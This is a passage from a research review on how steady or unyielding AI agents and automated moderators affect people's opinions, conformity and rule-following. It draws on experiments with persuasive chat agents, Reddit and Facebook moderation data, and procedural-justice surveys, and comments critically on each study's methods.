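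People were also less willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it, by about half a point on a five-point scale. They made that judgement afterwards, while looking at the sentence, so some may have decided that an AI wrote it because they disliked it. This reluctance disappeared in the group with 75 per cent AI. Chen and colleagues interpret this as pressure to conform overcoming resistance to AI, but the six people in that group had been paid to match such sentences for 40 rounds and may have got used to them.

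### Dissenters that hold out and agents that switch sides

The agents in Chen's game all pulled in roughly the same direction. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, tested what happens when agents disagree with one another. Each of 127 people in Britain and the United States chatted with three agents built on GPT-4o. Some participants faced three agents that opposed them throughout. Others faced one agent that opposed them throughout and two that supported them. A third group started with one opponent and two supporters, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

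Everyone discussed one question of values, such as whether customers must always leave a tip, and one question of fact, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family. They gave their opinion on a scale from −50 to 50 at the start and after each of four rounds.

People moved little on questions of values, and the three versions did not differ reliably. About one in ten changed sides at any point. On factual statements, three steady opponents moved people furthest from their first answers. They moved people significantly further than spreading dissent did in every round, and significantly further than a lone dissenter did in the last two. The effects of the lone dissenter and spreading dissent did not differ reliably.

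Those comparisons count movement in either direction, so someone who dug in against the agents counts as having moved. The coefficients of Lee and Lee's statistical model also give the average net movement towards the opposing view on factual statements, in points on the 100-point scale:

| Agents | After round 2 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Three steady opponents | 10 | 16 |
| One steady dissenter | 13 | 14 |
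| One dissenter, then two more | 0 | 8 |

The 13-point gap in favour of the steady dissenter over spreading dissent must reflect chance differences between the people or their topics, because it was already there after two rounds, when people in both versions had seen exactly the same thing, one dissenter and two supporters. The later rounds are more informative, since people moved another 8 or 9 points towards the dissenting view once agents began switching sides, while those with a steady dissenter hardly moved further. None of these differences in net movement was statistically significant, so we can conclude only that the experiment doesn't support the idea that a steady lone dissenter persuades more than a growing group.

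Even a clear advantage for spreading dissent wouldn't show that changing one's mind is persuasive, because people in that version faced three opponents by the end instead of one. The original dissenter was also equally steady in both versions, and only the other agents changed.

Switching made the agents somewhat less credible. People rated the agents as less predictable when two of them switched than when all three kept their positions, with one dissenting from the other two. On factual statements, people also rated the switching group as less competent. Trust did not differ reliably between the two versions. Some of the drop in competence ratings may have come from disagreement, because the ratings averaged all three agents, and by the end none of the switching group agreed with the person.

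People's comments help explain why the effect was mixed. When agents joined the dissenter, one person wrote, "I felt I must have missed something." Another found the sudden shift confusing and described agreeing publicly without being convinced. People also criticized steady agents. Some thought three agents that always agreed with one another seemed scripted, and some thought a dissenter was stubborn when it repeated vague objections. The dissenter did better when it gave dates or definitions. This fits Mugny's finding that a consistent minority can lose support by being rigid.

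*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a workshop paper from April 2026, reanalyses the same experiment, although it looks like a report of a second one. The number of participants, the ethics approval and the main table of results are the same, and the paper refers readers to the earlier study for its methods. It therefore adds no independent evidence about how much people changed their opinions. It reports that a lone dissenter produced the smallest change, but the coefficients for spreading dissent are lower.

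It adds a closer reading of people's comments. Some people checked the agents' claims and became more sure of their first view, some moved towards the agents' view, and some went back and forth. When agents changed position without explanation, some people suspected that they were following a crowd or a script. Lee and Lee suggest that agents should briefly say why they changed position, which could preserve their credibility, but they did not test this.

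Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested more directly how an agent that never changes its mind affects people. In Japan, 480 people discussed healthy eating with an agent that tried to persuade them to eat better. Most were joined by a second agent called Yuu, labelled as a dialogue agent, which the first agent also tried to persuade. Yuu raised doubts at first. In some conversations it was persuaded in the third of five turns, and in others it never was.

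People's attitudes to eating well improved by 0.36 points less, on a five-point scale, when the second agent never gave way than when there was no second agent. When the second agent first chatted with people and later gave way, their attitudes improved by 0.63 points more than with the unyielding agent. People became noticeably more accepting in the same turn as the agent did.

People followed the agent both when it held out and when it changed its mind, so the results don't show that it had more influence when it changed its mind. Compared with having no second agent, the unyielding agent shifted attitudes by 0.36 points and the yielding one shifted them by 0.27 points in the opposite direction. Only the first shift was statistically significant. The yielding agent had also spent two turns raising doubts before it changed its mind, which may have cancelled some of its effect. An agent doesn't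 need to be unyielding to influence people, but one that holds out can stop them from changing when they otherwise would.

### A robot that admits its mistakes

People often expect a consistent machine to also be flawless. *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to testing whether that affects a group. In each of 51 groups, three people and a small humanoid robot played 30 rounds of a game in which everyone had to complete a railway track for the team to succeed. The experimenters rigged the game so that every player, including the robot, failed twice.

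After each round, the robot made a vulnerable remark, made a neutral one or said nothing, depending on the group. The vulnerable remarks included jokes, personal stories, such as one about its football team, and apologies for its mistakes. The neutral remarks were facts about the game, and the neutral robot never mentioned its mistakes.

People in groups with the vulnerable robot talked for an average of 254 seconds over the game, compared with 124 seconds with the neutral robot and 120 with the silent one. Most of that talk was with one another. People with the vulnerable robot also described their groups as more positive and more fun. Groups with the vulnerable or neutral robot shared talking time more equally than groups with the silent one, but the vulnerable robot's groups were no more equal than the neutral robot's.

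This experiment is mainly evidence about even temper, since the neutral robot kept the same factual tone whether the team won or lost. It doesn't test flawlessness itself, because the robot made the same two mistakes in every group. It also doesn't isolate the effect of admitting mistakes. The robot could apologise for its own failures after only two of the 30 rounds, so most of its vulnerable remarks must have been about something else, and the jokes alone might have got people talking.

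Traeger and colleagues measured how much people talked but not whether they agreed. More conversation could make a group less dependent on the machine, because members hear more of one another's views. It could also give members more chances to pressure each other to conform. In the history group, a moderator that wrote "I got that removal wrong" might lead members to discuss the rule, which its usual two sentences would not do. Nobody has tested whether members would then follow the rule more or less.

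### Steadiness without immovability

There is stronger evidence that immovability influences groups than that steadiness does. Fixed colours, persistent agents and the peer that never gave way all affected what groups did. An immovable agent can help a group reach a good answer, weaken its consensus or keep its members where they started, depending on whether its position is right and what else is influencing people. An AI agent that never concedes therefore won't necessarily bring everyone round to its view.

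Only Shirado and Christakis changed steadiness and little else. Their steady bots made people more regular, and one might expect a similar effect from a moderator that never misses a case. But the colouring game had no norms, penalties or opinions, and a moderator does not usually change its decision as soon as its neighbours change theirs. The result from Chen and colleagues' weaker model also fits the idea that unsteady agents have less influence, but the model's lower ability could explain it equally well.

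A modest change to Chen's game would separate the effect of steadiness from the effect of refusing to change. The group could describe six recurring figures instead of one. A steady but movable agent would give a figure the same description each time until a partner proposed a better one, then use that one consistently. An unsteady but immovable agent would vary its descriptions at random and ignore its partners' descriptions. If people converged more on the steady agent's descriptions even though it adopted better ones, steadiness would have an influence of its own. Repeating the experiment with human confederates following the same two scripts would show whether it matters that the steady partner is a machine.

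## Moderation by bots and by people in real communities

Steady bots made people steadier in Shirado and Christakis's colouring game, but players there could not break rules or have posts removed. Both happen often on Reddit, a site made up of discussion groups called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. Many groups also use AutoModerator, a tool that removes or flags posts that meet conditions set by the moderators, such as containing a banned word. Much of this activity is public, so researchers can follow what people do after a bot or a person removes their post.

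### Posting again after a removal

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, collected 11.8 million messages from January 2021 to December 2025 in which Reddit moderators explained a removal to a particular user. They classified the moderators by username, counting names containing "bot" or "auto" as bots, names containing "modteam" as accounts shared by a moderating team, and the rest as personal accounts.

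They looked for three responses. Rule compliance means staying active without breaking the rules again, self-censorship means posting much less or leaving, and resistance means continuing to break the rules. Each user received a score between 0 and 1 for each response. Self-censorship depends on how much the user posted before and after the removal:

change = ln(posts after / (posts before + 1))

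self-censorship = 1 / (1 + e^(1.443 × (change + 1.846)))

The extra 1 stands for the removed post. Suppose a member of the history group wrote nine posts in the month before one of her posts was removed. If she writes ten in the following month, her posting hasn't changed and her score is 0.07. If she writes five, her score is 0.16, and if she writes only one, it is 0.66. The score passes 0.5 when posting falls by about 84 per cent, a drop that only one Reddit user in twenty would match in an ordinary month.

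Resistance depends on how often moderators act against the user again:

rate = further removals / (later posts + further removals)

resistance = 1 / (1 + e^(−20 × (rate − 0.5)))

The printed formula has 0.2 where this one has 20, but the paper's text gives 20, and only that value reproduces the median score it reports. Rule compliance is whatever the other two leave over:

rule compliance = (1 − self-censorship) × (1 − resistance)

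Users moderated by bots scored 0.078 higher on rule compliance than those moderated by team accounts, and 0.045 higher than those moderated by personal accounts. They scored lower on self-censorship, by 0.085 compared with team accounts and 0.072 compared with personal accounts. For scale, the history group member's self-censorship score would rise by 0.09 if she posted half as much as usual. The gaps were modest when the removal was for formatting and much wider when it was for harmful or illegal content.

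These two findings are less separate than they appear. If the member writes eight more posts and has two others removed, her resistance score is only 0.002, so she counts as almost perfectly compliant. Most users had a resistance score of practically zero, whoever moderated them. High rule compliance in this study therefore mostly means that people kept posting, and is weak evidence that they followed the rules more closely.

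The self-censorship formula is also undefined for someone who never posts again, because zero has no logarithm. If Zhou and colleagues gave those users a score of 1, the low averages (0.08 after removals for formatting and 0.15 after removals for harmful content) would mean that few people stopped posting. If they excluded those users, the averages would leave out the most complete form of self-censorship.

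### Different moderators, different cases

Nobody assigned these users to a bot or a person at random, and bots and people do different work. In the moderation logs that *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) examined, 76.4 per cent of bots' actions removed something, compared with 29.3 per cent of human moderators' actions. Zhou and colleagues looked only at explained removals, but even these differed a good deal:

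| | Bots | Team accounts | Personal accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 10.2 million | 0.6 million | 1.1 million |
| Share about account issues | 55% | 18% | 15% |
| Share about harmful or illegal content | 0.5% | 7% | 4% |
| Messages per user | 1.31 | 1.04 | 1.07 |

Account issues include being new, unverified or short of karma, the score that Reddit users earn from other people's votes. Someone who lacks karma hasn't misbehaved and can fix the problem by collecting votes elsewhere, while a new account only needs time. These users may never trigger the same filter again, whether or not they have learned anything. New accounts also distort the self-censorship score. Someone who joined three days before the removal had little time to post beforehand, so even modest activity afterwards looks like growth.

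The bots' advantage persisted within every type of violation, so account issues can't explain all of it. But cases of the same type can still differ. Suppose a filter in the history group removes every post containing "shoot" as a possible threat, including one about a photo shoot in 1910. Its author will probably change the word and keep posting. A volunteer who reads the posts will remove only the real threats and may ban the people who made them, and those bans could be counted in the study as self-censorship. Users moderated by the bot would then look better behaved, especially for serious violations, where Zhou and colleagues found the widest gaps.

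The communities differed too. Bots left messages in 51,738 subreddits, team accounts in 1,559 and personal accounts in 7,964. At least 42,000 of the subreddits with bot messages therefore had none from team or personal accounts, which means much of the comparison is between different communities.

The speed and wording of the removals also differed. AutoModerator can act as soon as someone posts. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) reports that volunteers often took hours in ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. When a post is removed after several hours, the person who wrote it can lose a conversation as well. Zhou and colleagues found less resistance after messages with a warm tone and more after long ones, especially when the removal concerned harmful content. Their comparison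 of bots with people did not hold the wording constant.

An earlier study, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019), found no such advantage for bots. It analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that explaining removals reduced the odds of future ones, but that it made no significant difference whether a person or a bot gave the explanation. The two results are compatible, because the earlier study counted later removals, while the bots' advantage in the newer study was mostly in how much people went on posting.

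Most of the bots in both studies were probably simple filters rather than language models. A filter that checks karma has no tone or position to keep consistent, so the results may not hold for an AI agent that reads a post, judges it and discusses the decision with its author.

### Impersonal or steady?

Zhou and colleagues credit the bots' results to an "impersonality advantage". They suggest that people see removal by a bot as the application of a rule, but removal by a person as a judgement of them. A judgement threatens their sense of freedom, which can cause reactance or withdrawal.

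Users moderated by team accounts censored themselves most, which is hard to fit into this explanation. A message from a team account has no person's name on it, so it should feel less personal than one from an individual volunteer. Zhou and colleagues argue that a team account is neither clearly human nor clearly automated, so users think an appeal is hopeless and withdraw. But appealing to a karma filter seems no more promising, and the researchers did not ask users what they thought about appeals.

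A bot's filter applies its rule the same way every time. One volunteer is less consistent, and a team account may be even less so, because several people with different standards use the same name. If consistency encourages people to keep posting within the rules, bots should do best, personal accounts next and team accounts worst. Zhou and colleagues found this order for both rule compliance and self-censorship.

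This explanation fits, but it is only a guess, since nobody measured how consistent the accounts were. Most users also had little chance to notice. On average they received barely more than one message from any type of moderator, and they couldn't tell from a single removal whether the moderator treats like cases alike. They would have to learn this from other people's removals or from the general reputation of bots. We would also expect the same order from the mix of cases, because team accounts dealt with the largest share of harmful content and bots with the smallest.

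Reddit's records could provide a better test. Researchers could find groups of nearly identical posts, calculate how often each volunteer moderator treated them alike, and check whether people moderated by the more consistent volunteers were more likely to stay and follow the rules. Comparing volunteers only with each other would rule out any effect of labeling a moderator as a bot. Researchers would still need to compare similar removals, since volunteers who mainly check formatting will look more consistent than those who judge insults.

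### Patient chatbots for people who post insults

If people respond better when they don't feel judged, a moderator that never loses its temper might have more influence on them. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a related field experiment, run with the moderators of seven large subreddits between August 2023 and April 2024. The researchers invited people to talk to a chatbot after one of their comments was removed, if a classifier had also rated it as toxic. About 12 per cent (893 people) agreed, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of five styles of chatbot or to a control group that had no conversation.

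In the first wave, one chatbot explained what was wrong with the comment, another told stories to make the point, and a third referred to the community's rules. People often found these chatbots condescending. One person asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" For the second wave, Foote and colleagues made the chatbots more casual and moved the conversation away from the removed comment. One chatbot asked what makes online discussions productive, and the other asked about something the person had done online and was not proud of.

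The chatbots stayed calm when people insulted or tried to trick them, and many of those people gave up. Others talked seriously about their own behaviour. The share of conversations with some self-reflection rose from 12 per cent in the first wave to 34 per cent in the second, while the share with some hostility fell from 29 to 11 per cent. Several people thanked the chatbot or said they would try to do better.

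Their behaviour did not measurably improve in the four weeks after the removal. Foote and colleagues compared the average toxicity of people's comments, the share that were toxic, whether moderators removed anything else, and how much people posted. None of the five styles differed significantly from the control group on any of these measures. People who had reflective conversations did not improve more than those who didn't.

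One explanation is that reflective people had little room for improvement. People whose comments had been more toxic before the experiment were more likely to have hostile conversations, so the best conversations may have been with people who rarely caused trouble anyway. Some people may also have told the chatbot what they thought was expected, which would be a kind of public compliance even though the conversation was private.

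The experiment is an incomplete test of even temper because it compared a patient conversation only with no conversation. A chatbot's patience might work much better than a volunteer's irritation even if it changed behaviour no more than silence did. The experiment could also have missed a modest improvement, because its 893 participants were split among five styles and two control groups.

The chatbots used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models from 2023 that are now several generations old. Newer models might be less condescending and more persuasive, but better arguments may not have helped, because some participants already knew they had behaved badly, and others knew and didn't care. The chatbots also had no power over these people, and no other members were watching. The history group's software has a different kind of influence from a polite private chat, because it can delete a post in front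 of everyone.

### Deletion just above a threshold

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, measured the effects of automated moderation using 412 million comments that American adults posted on Facebook between June and August 2022. Facebook's software scored each comment on how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. It hid comments that scored above one threshold, so people saw them only if they chose to view all comments. It deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and warned the people who wrote them.

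Comments just below the deletion threshold are much like those just above it, so any sudden difference in what their authors do next should come from the deletion. The threshold did not decide every case, because a user's report could lead to the deletion of a comment with a lower score, and other systems could spare one with a higher score. The researchers therefore divided one jump by another:

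effect of deletion = jump in later behaviour at the threshold / jump in the chance of deletion at the threshold

For example, if at the threshold the chance of deletion rose from 20 to 70 per cent and later violations fell by 0.06 per person, each deletion would have prevented 0.06/0.5 = 0.12 violations.

Among people with no recent violations, deletion reduced violations over the next week by 0.12, from about 0.23 just below the threshold. It also reduced their total comments by 4.6, from about 13. Over four weeks, the reduction in violations was 0.19, while the reduction in comments shrank to 2.0 and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers concluded that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting.

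That is a fair summary of the totals, but the totals are cumulative. About 60 per cent of the four-week reduction in violations came in the first week, when people were also commenting about a third less. People did not cancel out this early improvement by breaking more rules later, but that doesn't mean they went on breaking fewer rules every week. The four-week estimate for comments is also very imprecise, running from ten fewer to six more, so some people may well have kept quiet for longer.

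Deletion also affected bystanders. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, removing one comment reduced later violations by other people by about 0.88 per thread. Threads just below the threshold had about 1.5 later violations in total. Facebook left no sign of the deleted comment, so bystanders could not have learned a rule from its removal, as members of the history group can from a public notice. They probably broke fewer rules because the comment wasn't there to anger them. This influence was hidden, because they behaved differently without any way of knowing that a moderator had acted. But it isn't conformity to a norm, and the researchers did not detect it in longer threads.

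Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on its author or anyone else, possibly because authors don't respond to a sanction nobody tells them about. But the results for hiding and deletion aren't directly comparable, because hiding applied to milder comments, and the researchers could measure deletion only against hiding, not against leaving the comment alone.

Like Dušek and Traxler's speed-camera study, this one isolates the effect of being caught, not the effect of more consistent enforcement. The method works only because the software treats nearly identical comments differently when they fall on opposite sides of its threshold. Even if the software applies that threshold perfectly, it can look arbitrary to two people who wrote almost the same thing.

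Deletion by people can have a similar effect. In ChangeMyView, volunteers removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018. Some users kept commenting in the hours between breaking a rule and having the comment removed, and Srinivasan and colleagues used that delay to separate the effect of the removal from the effect of having been in an argument. Removal reduced rule-breaking immediately afterwards, but they found no evidence that it made people's language less toxic. Since both machines and volunteers can deter people by deleting comments, the effect doesn't depend on a machine's consistency. Consistency might still make it stronger, but the two studies are too different for a comparison of their effect sizes to settle that.

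### Rules that people see before they post

Moderators can also influence people without enforcing rules more strictly. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes an experiment on r/science, a subreddit that had 13.5 million subscribers. Over 29 days, software pinned a comment stating the community's rules to the top of a random subset of 2,190 discussions. The moderators kept themselves unaware of which discussions displayed the rules, so enforcement should have been the same in both groups.

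Where the rules were visible, newcomers' comments were 8 percentage points more likely to comply with them, and newcomers wrote 70 per cent more comments on average. In the previous month, moderators had removed about 52 per cent of newcomers' comments. If displaying the rules cut that rate to 44 per cent, moderators would remove about 75 of 170 comments instead of 52 of 100, so they might have more work even though a larger share of comments complied.

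This isolates the effect of making the norm visible, which did not require a more consistent moderator. But the experiment can't show whether anyone changed their behaviour. The published version, *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms* (2019), mentions that the rules could have influenced how people behaved and who chose to join. If the notice mainly attracted newcomers who already liked strict rules, the discussion would look more conformist even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

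Reminding people to be civil doesn't always help. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, placed 520 Americans in six private subreddits to discuss politics for four weeks. In two of the subreddits, members received reminders to stay civil and avoid offensive language. They found no effect on toxicity or on how evenly people took part. But toxicity was very low in all six communities, so there was little to reduce, and two communities per condition are too few to detect a small effect.

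When a rule is enforced also matters. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) tested a Reddit feature that checks a post while its author is writing it. On AskReddit, for example, every title must end with a question mark. Post Guidance can tell the author this and block the post until the title is right, whereas AutoModerator removes the post after it is submitted. The experiment covered 33 subreddits in the summer of 2023. It randomly gave Post Guidance to about half of the 97,616 people who started a post, and followed each person for 28 days.

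| | Without Post Guidance | With Post Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48,793 | 48,823 |
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |

People with Post Guidance submitted 13 per cent fewer posts, but slightly more of their posts survived, and AutoModerator removed 35 per cent less of what they wrote. Both groups faced a machine that applied fixed rules, so consistency doesn't explain the difference. The timing changed, but moderators also wrote new rules for Post Guidance, and people who saw its messages received an explanation. Even so, a consistent filter evidently leads to different behaviour depending on whether it acts before or after people post.

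The experiment provided little evidence that people became either more or less attached to the community. They visited on 1.4 per cent fewer days, a change that was not statistically significant. Newcomers and people who already knew the community responded similarly.

Some people may have got around the rules. Human moderators removed about as much in both groups overall, but among people who submitted at least one post, they removed 17.7 per cent more from those with Post Guidance. The researchers suggest that some people changed their drafts just enough to pass the software's check, leaving volunteers to find the posts that still broke the rules. In the history group, someone whose draft is blocked for containing "parking" might write "where I leave my car" instead. A rule that a machine applies the same way every time is easier to evade, because people can keep changing the wording until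 it passes.

However, the 17.7 per cent figure is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment. Post Guidance affected who submitted a post, so the two groups in this comparison were no longer random. People with the feature also contributed on 29.5 per cent more days, which gave moderators more to remove.

The gap in submitted posts is the clearest sign of influence that a removal log would not show. The people with Post Guidance submitted 6,978 fewer posts than a control group of almost the same size. Some of them must have abandoned a draft or never started another, and others may have decided that the post belonged elsewhere. They saw the message and could guess why they had stopped. Other members saw only the posts that appeared, so they could not tell how much of the apparent agreement about the rules came from automated messages shown privately to each author.

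## How people judge a machine moderator, and whether they notice its influence

Records from Reddit and Facebook show what people did after a moderator acted, but not what they thought of the moderator. People may follow a consistent moderator because they think it is fair, and that influence can work even if they notice it.

### Consistency as a reason to obey

Procedural justice is how fair people think the process behind a decision was, whether or not they like the result. *What Is Procedural Justice?* (Tyler, 1988) summarises six criteria for it that Gerald Leventhal proposed in 1980. Under these criteria, a fair procedure treats people consistently, keeps out favouritism, reaches accurate decisions, allows mistakes to be corrected, gives those affected a say and meets general ethical standards. The first criterion, consistent treatment, is close to steadiness.

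Tom Tyler has long argued that people obey rules largely because they see the authority behind them as legitimate, and that fair procedures lead them to see it that way. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, add that enforcing a rule by threat can weaken people's own commitment to it. A meta-analysis of 64 studies, listed in *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness* (2018), found that procedural justice, legitimacy and compliance correlated with one another, though the results varied widely.

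On this account, a member of the history group might stop posting about parking because the software removes everyone's parking posts, including the founders', and he thinks that is right. He knows why he stopped and could explain it if asked.

It is less clear how much consistency contributes to this sense of fairness. It was the most important of Leventhal's criteria in four early studies, but not in Tyler's own interviews. In 1984 Tyler surveyed people in Chicago by telephone and analysed the answers of 652 who had recently dealt with the police or courts. The table shows how strongly each criterion predicted whether they thought the procedure was fair, with the other criteria held constant.

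| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Authorities tried to be fair | 0.30 |
| Honesty | 0.23 |
| Politeness and concern for rights | 0.21 |
| Chance to state one's case and influence the decision | 0.17 |
| Quality of the decision | 0.17 |
| Somewhere to complain | 0.14 |
| Absence of bias | 0.07 |
| Consistency | 0.04 (not significant) |

Tyler's main explanation is that people lacked the information to compare cases. Someone who called the police about a noisy neighbour learns little from how the police treated a speeding driver. But consistency mattered more to people who got a bad result. Earlier interviews had also found that prisoners knew a lot about how police and courts usually behave and judged their own treatment against it.

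Tyler measured consistency by asking people whether their treatment was better than, worse than or the same as other people's, and elsewhere in the paper he used the same answers to measure how favourable the treatment was. People who were treated better than others benefited from inconsistency, so the low weight on consistency is poor evidence that people don't care about it.

Members of the history group see the same notice in place of every parking post, so they can compare cases more easily than people in Chicago could, and consistency might matter more to them. But what mattered most in Chicago was whether the authorities had tried to be fair, and it isn't clear that people would think a word filter was trying to be fair.

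For *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022) surveyed 10,487 people who had recently broken Twitter's rules and had to delete a tweet. Agreement that Twitter "treats everyone the same" had a correlation of 0.49 with thinking the process was fair, but only −0.07 with breaking the rules again within 90 days. Squaring these correlations shows that agreement accounts for about 24 per cent of the variation in perceived fairness and about half of one per cent of the variation in reoffending.

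Even the small link with behaviour may not be causal. A person who is angry with Twitter may rate it badly on everything and also break more rules. *Social media governance* (Tyler, Katsaros and colleagues, 2021) offers better evidence that treatment affects behaviour. Facebook users who received information about the rules in the week after a removal had fewer posts removed later. But that is an effect of explaining the rules, which a moderator can do without applying them consistently.

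### Impartial but not more legitimate

People readily believe machines are impartial. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed 93 American Facebook users four disputed posts, each with a decision to remove it or leave it up, and attributed each decision to a different source: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Of the four, 51 per cent of participants named the algorithm as the most impartial, and 9 per cent named the contractor.

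Participants can't have formed that belief by watching the algorithm work, because each saw only one of its supposed decisions, and Pan and colleagues had chosen all the decisions at random. People can evidently consider a machine impartial before it has treated any two cases alike.

The credit did not lead participants to see the algorithm as more legitimate. Pan and colleagues measured legitimacy by adding up ratings of satisfaction, trust, fairness and support for the moderator's authority, which gave a scale with a range of 20 points. The algorithm scored 1.81 points lower than the expert panel, and its score did not differ reliably from the contractor's. Agreement with the decision mattered far more and could change the score by about 7.4 points.

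A quarter of participants commented that an algorithm can't follow nuance and context. In Leventhal's terms, they doubted its accuracy. A moderator that removes every post containing "parking" treats like cases alike only if all those posts are alike, but it would also remove a post about the history of the town's first parking meters.

Human moderators often draw finer distinctions. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, studied 13 online communities through interviews and observation. One community banned self-promotion except on "Promo Friday", and a UFO group set up a separate channel for arguments, with looser rules. Moderators often looked at a person's profile and earlier posts before deciding whether to remove something.

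These exceptions can be consistent. If everyone may promote their work on Fridays, the moderators are still treating like cases alike, since the day is part of what makes two posts comparable. Deciding case by case after reading someone's history is riskier, because members can't easily tell careful judgement from favouritism.

### Ambiguous comments and a gap that disappeared

If people mainly distrust a machine's grasp of context, they should doubt it more when context matters. Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues tested this at Cornell University in *Shall AI moderators be made visible?* (2022), using a simulated social network for sharing pictures of food. According to Newswise, nearly 400 people logged in over two days, thinking they were trying out a new site. They came across a clearly or ambiguously harassing comment that a moderator had acted on. The site attributed the moderation to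 other users, to AI or to nobody in particular.

When the comment was ambiguous, people questioned the trustworthiness of the AI's decision and the system's accountability more than they did with the other sources. When the comment was clearly harassment, they trusted all three about equally. The software and the volunteer in the history group might therefore get similar ratings for removing insults but different ones for removing a borderline joke. Participants saw only one moderated comment, so they could not judge consistency.

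Opinions of AI moderators may also be changing. *Perceptions of AI as a Misinformation Moderator* reports two experiments, with 698 people in total, in which a human or an AI corrected misinformation in a group chat. In the first experiment, people rated the AI as less effective than the human when it argued that the misinformation could cause harm. That gap was gone in the second experiment, a year later. Group size did not affect how effective the AI seemed.

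The researchers suggest that people may have grown more accepting of AI between the two experiments. That is plausible, but two experiments can't establish a trend, and the two groups of participants may have differed in other ways. Some doubts about AI moderators also remain. *AI Claims Authority* (Chen, Dai and Mou, 2026) found that AI lost credibility when it corrected misinformation by appealing to authority. A moderator that answers every objection by citing the rules could have the same problem, although that study was about facts, not rules.

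Participants in these recent experiments rated trust, effectiveness and credibility. They were not asked whether the AI treated similar cases the same way, so the results can't show whether perceived consistency raised or lowered those ratings.

### A machine that hears no excuse

People also object that they can't reason with a machine. The best recent evidence comes from hiring. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, had 1,919 American job seekers make eight choices, each between two imaginary systems for screening applicants. The systems varied at random in several features, including who made the decision, how many qualified people they wrongly rejected, and whether applicants could appeal to a human.

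An option to appeal made people 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system. Having a human make the final decision made them 27.2 points more likely to choose it, about the same effect as cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent (28.5 points).

If people valued appeals only for correcting mistakes, they should value an appeal more when there are more mistakes to correct. In the simplest case, its value would be proportional to the error rate, so an average of 15.6 points would mean about 8 points at an error rate of 10 per cent and 23 points at 30 per cent. Wang and colleagues found almost no change, and their test ruled out a difference of more than 3 points in either direction.

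They take this as a sign that people value an appeal partly for its own sake. People may also have just seen "available" next to a feature and counted it as a plus without thinking about the error rate. Still, nothing here suggests that people would give up appeals for a more accurate machine. That is a problem for a moderator that won't reconsider its decisions, however consistent it is. The history group's members might accept identical treatment and still resent having nobody to explain themselves to.

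### Unnoticed influence and accepted influence

Whether people notice influence is separate from whether they accept it. Three members of the history group could stop posting about parking for different reasons. The first thinks the rule is fair. The second thinks it is silly but complies publicly because she is tired of losing posts. Both know that the moderator influenced them. The third has gradually stopped thinking of recent events as something to write about and, if asked, says he was never very interested in them.

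Only the third has not noticed the influence. Whether he would accept it depends on how he would respond to learning about it. If someone showed him his old posts and the removals that followed, he might not mind, or he might start writing about the new bypass again. No moderation study described here has tested this.

Evidence from other settings suggests that some people are influenced by others without noticing. When Californians explained why they saved energy, they underestimated the effect of their neighbours' example. Asch's subjects also underestimated how much the group had influenced them, but this is weaker evidence because they may have noticed the influence and been unwilling to admit it.

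Telling people that a source is an AI often leaves its influence intact. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study in which 955 people discussed a doubtful belief with an AI. It made no difference whether the researchers presented the AI as an AI or as a human expert. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, based on 554 people, concludes that chatbots reduce these beliefs even though people perceive them as AI. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot that added missing arguments broadened the discussion even when people knew it was AI. Shirado and Christakis's labelled bots also kept their effect on how people played.

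In the first three of these studies, though, the AI influenced people with arguments they could read and assess. The results suggest that people accept arguments from something they know is a machine. They are weaker evidence about influence that builds up over hundreds of removals. Members of the history group can see from an "AI moderator" label who removed a post, but not how the removals have changed what they write.

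### Human moderators who follow a machine's advice

Members may also deal with a human moderator who is following a machine's advice. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) had 50 people judge disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review site similar to Yelp. Some judged alone, while others saw a suggestion labelled as AI. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, using verdicts and reasons from the site's volunteer reviewers.

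Li and colleagues also wrote versions of each dispute that kept the facts but changed something that should not matter, for example by adding "This is the platform's rule" to one side's statement. If a judge's verdict shifts between versions, the judge is treating like cases differently. People who judged alone showed five biases of this kind in favour of the more powerful side. With the suggestions, most of these biases weakened, but one grew stronger and a new one appeared.

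The supposed AI suggested the same verdict for every version of a dispute, and on the whole it seems to have made the human judges more consistent too. This is some of the most direct evidence that a machine's consistency can make the people who enforce rules more consistent. But no judges saw the same suggestions labelled as human, or suggestions that varied between versions, so they may have responded to the AI label, the consistent verdicts or just the well-written reasons.

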